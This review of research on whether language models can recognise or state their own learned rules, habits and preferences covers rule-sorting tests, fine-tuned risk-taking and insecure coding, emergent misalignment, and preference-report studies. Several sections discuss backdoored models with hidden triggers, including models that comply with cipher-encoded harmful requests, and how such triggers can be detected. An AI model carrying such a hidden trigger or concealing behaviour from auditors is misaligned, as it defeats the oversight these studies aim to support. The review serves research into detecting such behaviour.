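Before asking a model about a rule, the researchers checked that it sorted texts by that rule. Because several rules can fit the same ordinary texts, they altered texts in 15 ways, for example by changing capitals, substituting synonyms or inserting an instruction to answer True. In a similar problem about repeating "frog", they changed one "frog" to "fro g" so that the word no longer repeated. If a model's labels still fit the rule on such texts, the rule describes its behaviour well. The model could still be following a more complicated rule, such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", that gives different labels only on texts nobody tried.

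### GPT-4 could do both, GPT-3 neither

Sherburn and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the three kinds of rule it applied best when sorting ordinary texts. The table gives percentages. The fifth column corrects for the 50% that guessing would score in the multiple-choice task.

| Model | Sorts ordinary texts | Sorts altered texts | Picks the rule | Picks the rule, corrected | States the rule |
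|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest GPT-3) | 96 | 82 | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Babbage | 92 | 73 | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | −13 | 1 |
| Davinci (largest GPT-3) | 99 | 90 | 45 | −10 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 72 |

The negative scores are within the margin of error of zero, so no GPT-3 model could pick the rule. GPT-4 always picked the rule but stated it 72% of the time.

Some of that gap probably comes from having only one decoy, since a correct statement had to exclude every other rule as well.

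GPT-4 was also trained to follow instructions, unlike the GPT-3 models. Sherburn and colleagues accept that this may explain part of its success, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because GPT-3 did badly even after they fine-tuned it for the task.

### Training GPT-3 to explain itself

Before fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 sorted ordinary texts with more than 90% accuracy for only five of the 29 kinds of rule. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and including worked reasoning made little difference. After the researchers trained the model on 300 sorting problems, it passed 90% for 20 kinds. They kept ten of these and trained the model on 500 problems with altered texts, until it passed 90% on both ordinary and altered texts for all ten.

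All the later findings about GPT-3's explanations come from these ten kinds of rule, which all concern the presence or position of a particular word. GPT-3 never learned to classify reliably by alphabetical order, for example, so the experiment couldn't test whether it can explain such a rule.

Even for the ten kinds of rule, the intended rule may not describe the model's behaviour exactly. The researchers repeated the training with one type of alteration left out, then tested the model on that type. The model scored above 90% on all ten kinds of rule when the left-out type was a planted instruction, but on only six when it was spaces inside words and three when it was formatting marks such as asterisks.

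They next trained some copies of the model to pick rules and others to state them. They trained each copy on some kinds of rule and tested it on others, so it couldn't repeat an explanation it had learned. Before this training, the model had stated none of the rules correctly. The other scores, as uncorrected percentages, were as follows.

| Rule | Picks it, before training | Picks it, after training | States it, after training |
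|---|---|---|---|
| Contains two given words | 84 | 95 | 0 |
| Contains two given words in sorted order | 81 | 50 | 40 |
| Contains a word at least a given number of times | 77 | 97 | 0 |
| Contains a word and a digit | 68 | 76 | 15 |
| Repeats one word and contains another | 65 | 86 | 0 |
| Contains a word | 60 | 95 | 5 |
| Ends with a word | 44 | 57 | 0 |
| Starts with a word | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Does not contain a word | 17 | 92 | 0 |
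| Does not start with a word | 8 | 73 | 0 |

Averaged over the ten rules and corrected for guessing, the score for picking the rule rose from 7% to 59% after training, while the score for stating it rose from 0% to 6%. The rule about sorted order showed the opposite pattern, since one copy of the model stated it 40% of the time and the other picked it at chance.

Before training, the model's average score was close to chance, but it doesn't seem to have been guessing. A model that guessed would score about 50% on every rule, but this one chose the wrong option 92% of the time when the rule was "does not start with the word W". It also did better on all five rules with an extra condition (a second word, a digit or a count) than on any of the five simpler ones, averaging 75% against 32%. It may have preferred longer or more specific descriptions and avoided negative ones, whatever the examples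 showed, which would have raised its scores on some rules and lowered them on others. After training, the two groups averaged 81% and 78%, so most of the preference had gone. Asking the model to choose without seeing the labelled texts would have measured the preference directly.

The free-form answers were often close. For texts ending in "sharp", a trained copy of the model answered that they contained "sharp" and a noun. For texts that did not contain "suffix", it answered that they contained "suffix" and a word starting with "s". In both cases the model identified the important word but got the relation wrong, and it received no credit. When the model chooses between two options, knowing the important word might sometimes be enough to pick the right one.

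Sherburn and colleagues suggest why GPT-3 could sort well but was poor at explaining the rule. Training it to sort may have added a simple step at the end of its computation that turns its final internal state into True or False. Nothing earlier in the model would then represent the rule in a form it could put into words. They did not test this idea.

### Similar words and likely rules

A model can also pick the right option because that option resembles the texts, a possibility Sherburn and colleagues raise themselves. In the "connect" problem, many of the texts mention "connect", and few if any are likely to mention "company". A program that only counted shared words would probably choose correctly. Because the rule determines both the right answer and which words recur, the program's success would look like self-knowledge.

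Decoys made from the same words would expose a model that chooses an option by its overall similarity to the texts. The dataset has some, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" beside "contains the word 'lizard'". Another control keeps the texts and both options but changes the labels so that the decoy becomes the right answer. A model that goes by overall similarity would choose the same option both times and score 50% across the two versions. A model that compared the options only with the texts labelled True might still pass this second control, so a careful experimenter would use both.

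Sherburn and colleagues give a similar warning about free-form answers. The model may state whichever rule is the likeliest continuation of the prompt, given its training data. When several texts share a word, "they contain that word" is an obvious continuation. That rule will often also describe how the model sorted the texts, so the model can state it correctly without using any information about its own sorting.

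The control is to ask a copy of the model that hasn't been trained to sort by the rule to state it. Ryd's *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* shows why this matters. In one task, a model had to look up the numbers for two symbols, add them and name the colour listed under the total. After training, it stated the rule correctly a substantial part of the time, but Ryd later realised that it had guessed addition about as often before training.

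Sherburn and colleagues also propose looking inside the model. If the same internal components contribute both to sorting texts and to stating the rule, the statement is more likely to come from the process that does the sorting. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from fine-tuned classifiers, and a researcher could compare such a rule with the model's own statement. But the recovered rules are approximations that hold for one version of a model and a limited range of texts.

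### The model's rule or the examples' rule

Even with these controls, a correct answer might show only that the model understood the examples. The model is asked what pattern most likely explains the labels above, with no mention of its own behaviour. It can see the labelled texts throughout, including in the tests of fine-tuned GPT-3, so another model could read them and find the same rule. GPT-4's scores show that it could work out a pattern and describe it, but they are not evidence of introspection or privileged access.

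The researchers tried to mark answers against the model's behaviour. They would have accepted an unexpected rule if it had described the model's labels across a wide range of texts, but each of the several hundred answers they read either gave the intended rule or contradicted the examples. They had selected models and rules so that the labels agreed with the intended rule, so an answer that described one correctly was likely to describe the other correctly too.

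When a model gets the pattern wrong, the rule it is using can be told apart from the true one. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 labelled objects such as "medium blue rectangle", asked it to state the rule, and had it label more objects. On 34 rules built from "and", "or" and "not", its final statement was equivalent to the true rule only 44% of the time. One wrong case is enough to make a whole rule wrong, so it is fairer to compare figures for individual labels. GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules for 96% of objects, while those rules explained 90% of the earlier labels it had been shown. On a sample of harder rules, which depended on the other objects in the set, the figures were 96% and 77%. GPT-4's statements therefore fitted its own labels better than they fitted the examples.

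That still doesn't show that GPT-4 knew how it sorted. It stated the rule before giving the labels, in the same answer, so it could have applied the rule it had just written. On the easier rules, asking for the rule also lowered accuracy late in the task from 99% to 93%, so the stated rule may not be the one GPT-4 used when it only had to sort. Loo and colleagues did not offer it a choice of rules either, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4 is better at recognising its rule than at stating it.

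Examples that fit two rules equally well would give a clearer test, because the model couldn't work out which rule it would use from the examples alone. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) uses sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. If every sentence labelled X mentioned both and every sentence labelled Y mentioned neither, either feature would explain the labels. An experimenter could then have the model label new sentences with only one of the features, without feedback, and see which feature it follows. In a separate conversation, the experimenter would show the model the original examples and ask which rule it would use, with and without options. Other models would also have to answer the question, in case they all prefer animals.

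### Newer models

No rerun of ArticulateRules on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. A rerun would probably need harder rules and closer decoys, because GPT-4 already picked the correct rule 100% of the time for the rules it used most accurately when sorting.

Ryd's experiments come closest to a replication. Ryd trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, to answer several kinds of problem without writing out any reasoning. One was a small board game in which a piece could capture only from certain squares. Both models got better at the game and at chess puzzles, but not at explaining the rules, and they often invented false ones. Ryd's requests for explanations included no labelled examples, so the models couldn't work out the answer from the prompt as GPT-4 could. However, the models had learned the tasks very narrowly, and long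 training on chess damaged their ability to discuss chess at all. Ryd also asked the models only to explain the rules in their own words, so the experiments don't show whether they would have recognised the right rule.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closer to testing a model's knowledge of its own behaviour. It adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and asks a model whether the hint would change the answer. The effect of the hint depends on the model answering, so it can't be inferred from a list of examples. Without special training, a Qwen model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It predicted the resulting answer correctly in 96% of cases where the hint made no difference, but in only 10% of cases where it did. A model that nearly always predicted "no change" would get similar results even if it had no information about how hints affect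 it.

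## Trained habits and hidden triggers

GPT-4 had the labelled examples in its prompt when it stated a sorting rule, so its answers may have come from the examples alone. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave models new habits by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The examples showed each habit but never described it. The researchers then questioned each model in a conversation that contained no examples, so its answers had to come from guesswork or from whatever the training had changed inside it.

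One habit was taking risks. The training set has 288 questions with two options each. In one, which *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* reproduces, the model chooses between a meme that will definitely get 100 likes and one that could get either 1,000 likes or none. A model being trained to take risks learns to answer with the letter of the second meme. The risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, and nothing labels it as risky. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the user to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it or revealing the aim.

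### A word, a number or a choice

The models could often describe what they had learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes a typical exchange: the researchers asked a model for its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". The models' numerical ratings of their own appetite for risk also matched their training.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three settings on open models. In one question about risk, they asked the model, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In another, they told it that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and asked for one word describing that behaviour. In a third, they asked for a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

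These formats don't allow a fair comparison between recognition and production. A model that has to give one word for its attitude to lotteries has few sensible answers besides "risky" and "cautious", so a guess would be right perhaps half the time, much as if the question had listed both. A number on a scale can be judged only against the number the model gave before training, and there is no obvious way to convert a rise from 40 to 70 into a percentage correct.

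Make Me Say is more promising for comparing questions with and without listed answers. One question lists ten words and asks which of them the model is trying to get the user to say. Others ask for a dictionary definition of the word, or for a film title that contains it, without listing any options. The two formats could be compared after correcting for guessing, but Bozoukov and colleagues pooled the answers into one score per habit, so the scores don't show which format was easier. With the smallest fine-tuning they tried, 100% of answers were correct for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the target words "ring" and "spring".

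All these questions name the situation, and models do far worse when a question doesn't. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained Qwen3 models to have a wide range of habits, such as adding errors when a user asks for a spelling correction. They then asked vague questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics that appeared only for certain types of prompts. The models described their habits less than 10% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the one with 0.6 billion. The vagueness is probably one reason, since a question like "Do you write secure or insecure code?" tells a model which behaviour to consider. It can't be the only reason, because many of these habits appear only in special circumstances.

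### When the habit answers the question

Some correct self-reports may be further examples of the habit. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of training made the models give harmful answers on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

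At each stage, the models rated themselves on pairs of traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. They answered in four formats: choosing one of the two words, giving a number, marking a rating scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits. The table shows the averages across model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any of this training, the averages were below 0.1.

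| Training | Harmfulness of behaviour | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rise and fall with the behaviour, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their own misalignment. However, a model that has learned to give wrong answers may also give wrong answers about itself. If it is asked whether it is honest or dishonest, "dishonest" would have been the wrong answer under its original training, so the model could give that answer without knowing anything about its behaviour.

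The retrained trivia models fit this explanation quite well. In the two smaller ones, harmful behaviour fell only from roughly 0.67 to 0.55, while the average self-rating across all three sizes fell from 0.62 to 0.14. After being retrained on correct answers, the smaller models seem to have gone back to describing themselves as harmless while still behaving badly.

Insecure code doesn't teach a model to answer questions wrongly, so the code models are a better test. Their self-rating rose to only 0.36. A model that answered at random would average about 0.5, and the researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in two of the four formats, so some of the rise could be due to confusion. Asking the models unrelated questions with known answers, such as whether they usually reply in English, would show whether they had started to misdescribe themselves generally.

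### One concept for acting and describing

Fine-tuning might also strengthen a general concept, such as "risky", that affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it by training only a small set of new weights added to one layer. These weights pushed the model's internal activity in almost the same direction whatever the text was about, even the Battle of Trafalgar.

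The researchers then trained only a bias vector, also called a steering vector, instead of new weights. The vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activity just before it answers. This was enough to teach the model to take or avoid risks, and the model's descriptions of the habit were at least as accurate as the fine-tuned model's. In the cautious model, the words closest to the direction that fine-tuning had added included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues propose that the model already had a representation of caution, which it used for many purposes, and that training simply strengthened it.

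Bozoukov and colleagues obtained similar results for insecure code and Make Me Say, where a trained vector produced about as many correct self-reports as fine-tuning had. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had nearly unrelated directions. When the researchers used the vector for one habit and asked about the other, only 10% to 22% of answers were correct. Training therefore doesn't seem to activate a model's general ability to describe itself.

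*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* holds that such reports require privileged access, and takes the bias vectors as a sign of an introspective mechanism. An internal change certainly causes the reports. But *Interim Research Report*, apparently an earlier account of Wang and colleagues' experiments, found that the answers hardly changed when the self-report questions were made impersonal by removing the word "you". The vector also affected choices and self-descriptions at about the same layers. Perhaps the model had become more likely to say "risky" whenever risk came up, and the word happened to be true of the model itself. The generic control, which asks the same questions about AI assistants in general, would test this.

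A vector may also contain a general push towards answering "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that such a push makes up part of a bias vector from experiments in which researchers insert concepts into a model's activity. One of Bozoukov and colleagues' questions was "Is the code you write vulnerable?", which a model with this push would answer correctly, but only because the push favours "yes". The push can't explain their results on risk, because those questions ask for a number or a word other than "yes".

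Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that strengthening a model's concept of risk often fails to change both its choices and its descriptions of itself. If a single concept governed both, both should change. They built steering vectors from several kinds of material and added them to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon that might burst, and self-reports with two questionnaires designed for people.

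Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change behaviour in any of 40. Vectors built from a model's own decisions in the gambling tasks changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaire answers. Vectors built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" affected both answers and behaviour, although most of their effect on behaviour disappeared after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers could also make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, by combining a vector that affected behaviour with one that affected self-reports.

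These models clearly don't have one setting for risk that controls everything. Still, vectors built from a model's own decisions kept only 7% of their effect from one gambling task to the other, so the vectors may have represented something like "turn over more cards". The 288 questions cover many situations, and a vector that works in all of them has to represent something they share. Fine-tuning may therefore affect a general concept only when the examples are varied enough. If so, a habit learned from one narrow task could change a model's behaviour without changing its description of itself.

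### Knowing that there is a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, usually a phrase. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks when the trigger was present and to behave as before when it was not. The models had some ability to detect that they had a backdoor.

The attempts to repeat this on Gemma 3 12B failed. In the first attempt in *Interim Research Report*, the backdoored models claimed to have a backdoor less often than both the original model and a control model whose training did not link the trigger to risk. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the researchers had trained the backdoored models to be cautious when the trigger was absent. When they corrected this, the backdoored models claimed a backdoor more often than the control model, as they should, but only as often as the original model. The researchers suggest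 that the earlier success was partly luck or that Gemma 3 12B is too small.

Wang and colleagues report the same failure. Their models took risks at the right times in almost 100% of new cases, but were worse than the untrained model at reporting the backdoor. The evidence that models know about their backdoors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they know about their simple habits.

The shared-concept explanation predicts some of this difficulty. In a model that always takes risks, the concept of risk is strong whenever the subject comes up, including in questions about the model itself. In a backdoored model, the concept may be strong only when the trigger is present, so an ordinary question would not activate it.

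Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, provide some support for this. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B to have seven hidden behaviours, such as answering in French whenever a certain marker appeared. The models did not report these behaviours by default. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity on the training examples differed from its activity on ordinary text. They then trained an adapter, a small removable set of weights, to keep the activity close to that difference while the model answered general questions about itself. The model gave a correct description in at least one of five attempts on 66% of questions across the seven behaviours and a control with nothing hidden.

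In the French example, they repeated the procedure at several points in the model's training. The correct reports appeared only once the model had largely learned the behaviour, so the adapter wasn't just repeating the training data. But the adapter did use that data to select which internal activity to strengthen, which helped the model a good deal. About 29% of all the model's answers described a behaviour it didn't have.

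Shenoy and colleagues trained a single adapter on many models with known habits, then used it on models with other habits. The adapter raised the share of correct reports to 77% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when the new habits were similar in kind to those used in training. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests, however, 59% of the answers it produced were false, including almost every answer about two of the hidden behaviours. An auditor who didn't already know the behaviour would have trouble telling the true reports from the false ones.

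Even with this help, the models tended to report the behaviour without the trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński accepted "I switch to writing my responses in French" as correct, although it doesn't mention the marker. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that complied with harmful requests written in cipher. With the adapter, seven of them correctly reported the compliance at least once, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages during training, so the models had never learned to write them.

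### From trigger to behaviour, but not back

By default, Betley and colleagues' models could not state their triggers. The proposed cause is the reversal curse, in which a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A" (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, *The Reversal Curse*, 2023). In that paper, a model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can say what she directed, but given the film's title, it is no more likely to produce her name than a random one. Training a backdoor likewise teaches the model to go from the trigger to the behaviour, but stating the trigger requires going from the behaviour to the trigger.

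The reversal curse depends heavily on the format of the question. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six models on invented facts of this kind, then asked for the name that matched each description, once as an open question and once with four options. In training, some facts gave the name first and others gave the description first. Scores on the open questions measure how many of the right words appear in the answer.

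| Order in training | Open question, score out of 100 | Four options, % correct | Four options, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3 to 3.9 | 65 to 78 | 53 to 71 |
| Description, then name | 85 to 94 | 22 to 31 | −4 to 9 |

When the name came before the description in training, the models could recognise the name but not produce it. When the description came first, they could produce the name but chose among four names at about chance. Lin and colleagues explain both results by a tendency to start from the names in a question and recall what goes with them. A model trained to go from names to descriptions can check each option this way. A model trained only to go from descriptions to names is hindered by the list because it starts from the names, even though it could have answered without the list.

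In backdoor training, the trigger comes before the behaviour, as the name comes before the description in the first row. A model shown the trigger among several decoys could go forward from each phrase to the behaviour, so it should pick out the trigger far more often than it can state it. The training order would explain this recognition advantage. In a test, however, the trigger might set off the behaviour and so affect the answer, or the model might choose the trigger only because it is familiar from training. Decoys that appeared equally often in training, but without the behaviour, would control for familiarity.

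Training in both directions is an obvious remedy. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. Betley and colleagues used a similar method, adding examples that gave the response first, followed by the prompt that had led to it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware* that this worked on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The models could now write a prompt containing the trigger when shown the behaviour and asked for a prompt that would lead to it.

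This supports the reversal curse as a cause, because adding examples in the missing direction removed the difficulty. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, since those examples trained the models on almost the same task, producing a prompt from a response.

The remedy hardly worked on smaller models. Shen and colleagues asked two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to name the trigger. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely the best of up to 200 guesses overlapped with the true trigger. Both models scored 0 after ordinary training, and 0.02 and 0.042 after training in both directions. They attribute the low scores to the models' weaker reasoning and to backdoors more complicated than those in the earlier work. Their test was also stricter, since the models had to name the trigger without seeing the behaviour.

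Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, worked much better. The model proposed possible triggers, and a program tested them on the backdoored model and rewarded those that produced the behaviour. After a short period of training, the models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately. But every reward gave the model new information about which phrases worked, so its later accuracy doesn't show that it knew the trigger before this training.

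## Trained preferences and the growth of accurate reports

A model can act on a preference that it can't yet state, and further training sometimes enables it to state that preference. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, each of whom chose between one kind of thing, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor.

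The options in each choice differed on five attributes. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means the character wants less. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character and never gave them the weights.

Suppose Macbeth has the invented weights in this table. Each condo gets a position from 0 to 1 on every attribute, where 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 is the top. The condo's score is the sum of these positions, each multiplied by the attribute's weight.

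| Attribute | Weight | Position, condo A | Position, condo B | Points, A | Points, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 40 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 36 | 12 |
| Ceiling height | −100 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −80 | −20 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Quiet | −30 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −15 | −27 |
| Walkability | 60 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12 | 24 |
| **Total** | | | | **−37** | **−1** |

Macbeth takes condo B, the smaller one with low ceilings. This choice alone doesn't reveal his weights, because someone who cared only about walkability would also take B. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had each model make 50 new choices per character, then used logistic regression to find the weights under which those choices are most likely.

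In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told it not to give its decision, so it had no choices to look back at. The table shows how closely the sets of weights agreed. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, but correlation ignores overall scale, so halving all the model's numbers would not change the result.

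| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model's choices, with the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Model's reports, with the weights in its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports, with the same weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model's reports after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't be the main explanation, because the original models had the same general knowledge and their reports were little better than chance. Still, 0.54 is a modest correlation. If both sets of numbers followed bell curves centred on zero, the model would get the direction of a preference right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

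### What training on reports added

The last row comes from a second round of fine-tuning, in which the models saw accurate reports for 50 of the characters. Plunkett and colleagues tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The reports for Macbeth contain nothing about Thor's random weights, so the models must already have had information about Thor that was missing from their earlier reports. Some of the improvement could come from better use of the scale, for instance if the models had tended to avoid negative numbers for things that people usually like.

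The same training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can use common sense both to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean and to report on that choice. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

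Every question included an instruction to imagine being someone else. A model that had learned "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth could report the weight correctly without knowing anything about itself. Asking what Macbeth prefers, without telling the model to play him, would help show whether the role matters.

The correlations also don't show that the reports depend on whatever drives the choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how training could produce accurate reports without this dependence. Examples of Macbeth choosing low ceilings might change how the model chooses and, separately, teach it to say that Macbeth dislikes high ones. They expect such stored knowledge to be less reliable in unfamiliar situations, since training can't supply a fact for every situation.

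Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but raise the same possibility. They also point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate its weights, as the researchers did. The model therefore has an advantage over an observer who sees one conversation, but may have none over an observer who sees fifty choices.

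### Accurate reports without training on reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose internals could be examined. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the choices of 100 characters and, at intervals, asked the models to report the preference weights. They never trained the models on reports.

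After 1,000 training steps, the weights in the choices of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights. Its reports, however, had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights in its choices. By step 3,000, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights had risen slightly, to 0.92, while the correlation between its reports and its choices had risen much more, to 0.83.

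Gareth Evans described tacit knowledge as serving a single purpose, and the model's knowledge at step 1,000 seems to fit that description. The model used its information about Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines to choose between machines, but hardly used it to describe that taste. By step 3,000, it could use the information for both.

Smaller models also learned to choose well, but none learned to report their preferences accurately when the researchers trained all their layers. The models with four and eight billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, meaning they tended to report the reverse of their own preferences, and nobody has explained why.

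### Moving preferences to earlier layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 64 in the largest Qwen3 model, with each layer working on the output of earlier ones. Fine-tuning put the preferences into an adapter with parameters in every layer. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers one after another, first from the bottom of the stack and then from the top, to see when the model's choices and reports stopped matching the intended preference weights. These changes came five or six layers earlier in the step-3,000 model than in the step-1,000 model.

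These results suggest that the model already had a mechanism for putting preferences into words, but that it could use the new preferences only once they appeared in early enough layers. A preference that first appears near the final layer can still change the answer from "A" to "B", but the layers that prepare a description may come before it, which would explain why the model fails to state the preference.

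The removals alone can't establish this, because two stages of training differ in many ways. The researchers therefore chose which layers to train in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately after they trained all 40. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Its choices still followed the intended weights, with correlations of at least 0.75.

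To check whether training fewer weights helps regardless of where they are, the researchers froze the early layers instead and trained the later ones. The correlation between reports and choices was about zero or negative in every case. In one of these tests they froze only the first five layers, so training could still store the preferences in layers 10 to 20, but the model's reports were still poor. Training those useful layers was apparently not enough when the later ones could also change.

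This is the best evidence for the account, because the researchers changed where the model could store its preferences and its reports changed too. But they don't explain why the preferences of the 32-billion-parameter model moved to an earlier location on their own, and a second family of models repeated only part of the pattern. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 produced accurate reports, but a much smaller version did not. In the larger model, accuracy either rose with the quality of the choices or stayed low, without the long delay seen in Qwen3. An adapter that produced accurate reports did store the preferences in the same early location.

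### Shared components for choosing and reporting

If choices and reports draw on the same information, the same model components should matter to both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which estimates how much each component contributes to an output without switching them off one by one.

They froze the step-1,000 and step-3,000 models and trained small new adapters on each, one for each new character, for only 24 steps. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the step-3,000 model reported accurately. They gradually increased each adapter's effect from zero to full strength and estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's answer. This gave one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting, which they compared by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when the lists have the same pattern and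 0 when they are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate group, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the other group, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. That fits the idea that the inaccurate models' reports relied on a layer that contained little of the preference.

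Because attribution scores are estimates, the researchers also activated only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their full effect. Even randomly chosen components recovered more in the accurate adapters, as one would expect if the two tasks shared many components.

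The groups' similarity scores overlapped, so the score can't reliably classify a single adapter. All the accurate adapters also used one frozen model and all the inaccurate ones used another, so some other difference between those models could have produced the gap. A test within the step-1,000 model avoids this problem by comparing the 100 characters that model was trained on. Characters whose weights the model reported more accurately tended to have higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

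Components shared by the choices and the reports count against Morris and Plunkett's worry that the reports have a separate cause, but they don't show that the model is examining its own choices. A stored fact about Gregor Samsa could influence both the choice and the report, much as a general concept of risk may influence both in a model trained to gamble.

### When the information is out of reach

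According to the location account, the model fails because the information becomes available too late in its computation, whereas in the reversal curse a model fails because it learned an association in only one direction. If the location account is right, a wrong or empty answer to an open question doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Letting the model reason in writing before it reports may be one way to avoid the problem. When Atkinson and colleagues did this with the 32-billion-parameter model, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training instead of collapsing early on. The text a model writes is fed back into its first layer, so a preference that first affects the text through late layers can reach the early ones on the next pass. For example, the model might work through a few hypothetical choices and report the pattern in them. The researchers tested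 this on only one training run and did not investigate how the reasoning helped.

Neither Plunkett and colleagues nor Atkinson and colleagues tested recognition. Their models had to supply numbers for attributes that the question named, which is closer to production with a strong hint. The trained models would make a recognition test fairly easy to run:

1. Estimate the weights for each character from the model's own choices, since the intended weights may differ from what it learned.
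2. Write four descriptions in words, one of which fits those weights. For the decoys, reverse all the preferences, give the same strengths to different attributes, and use the preferences that the original model expects the character to have.
3. Ask the model, in a new conversation and without written reasoning, which description is right. Label the descriptions with something other than A and B, because training has tied those letters to choosing a product.
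4. Ask for the numbers in another conversation, and count the answer as correct if they fit the accurate description better than any decoy.
5. Put the same questions to the original model, in case the accurate description stands out for some other reason.

A guess then has a 25% chance of being right in either format. Suppose the step-1,000 model picked the right description 60% of the time, but its numbers pointed to that description only 35% of the time. Corrected for guessing, the scores would be 0.47 and 0.13, a clear advantage for recognition.

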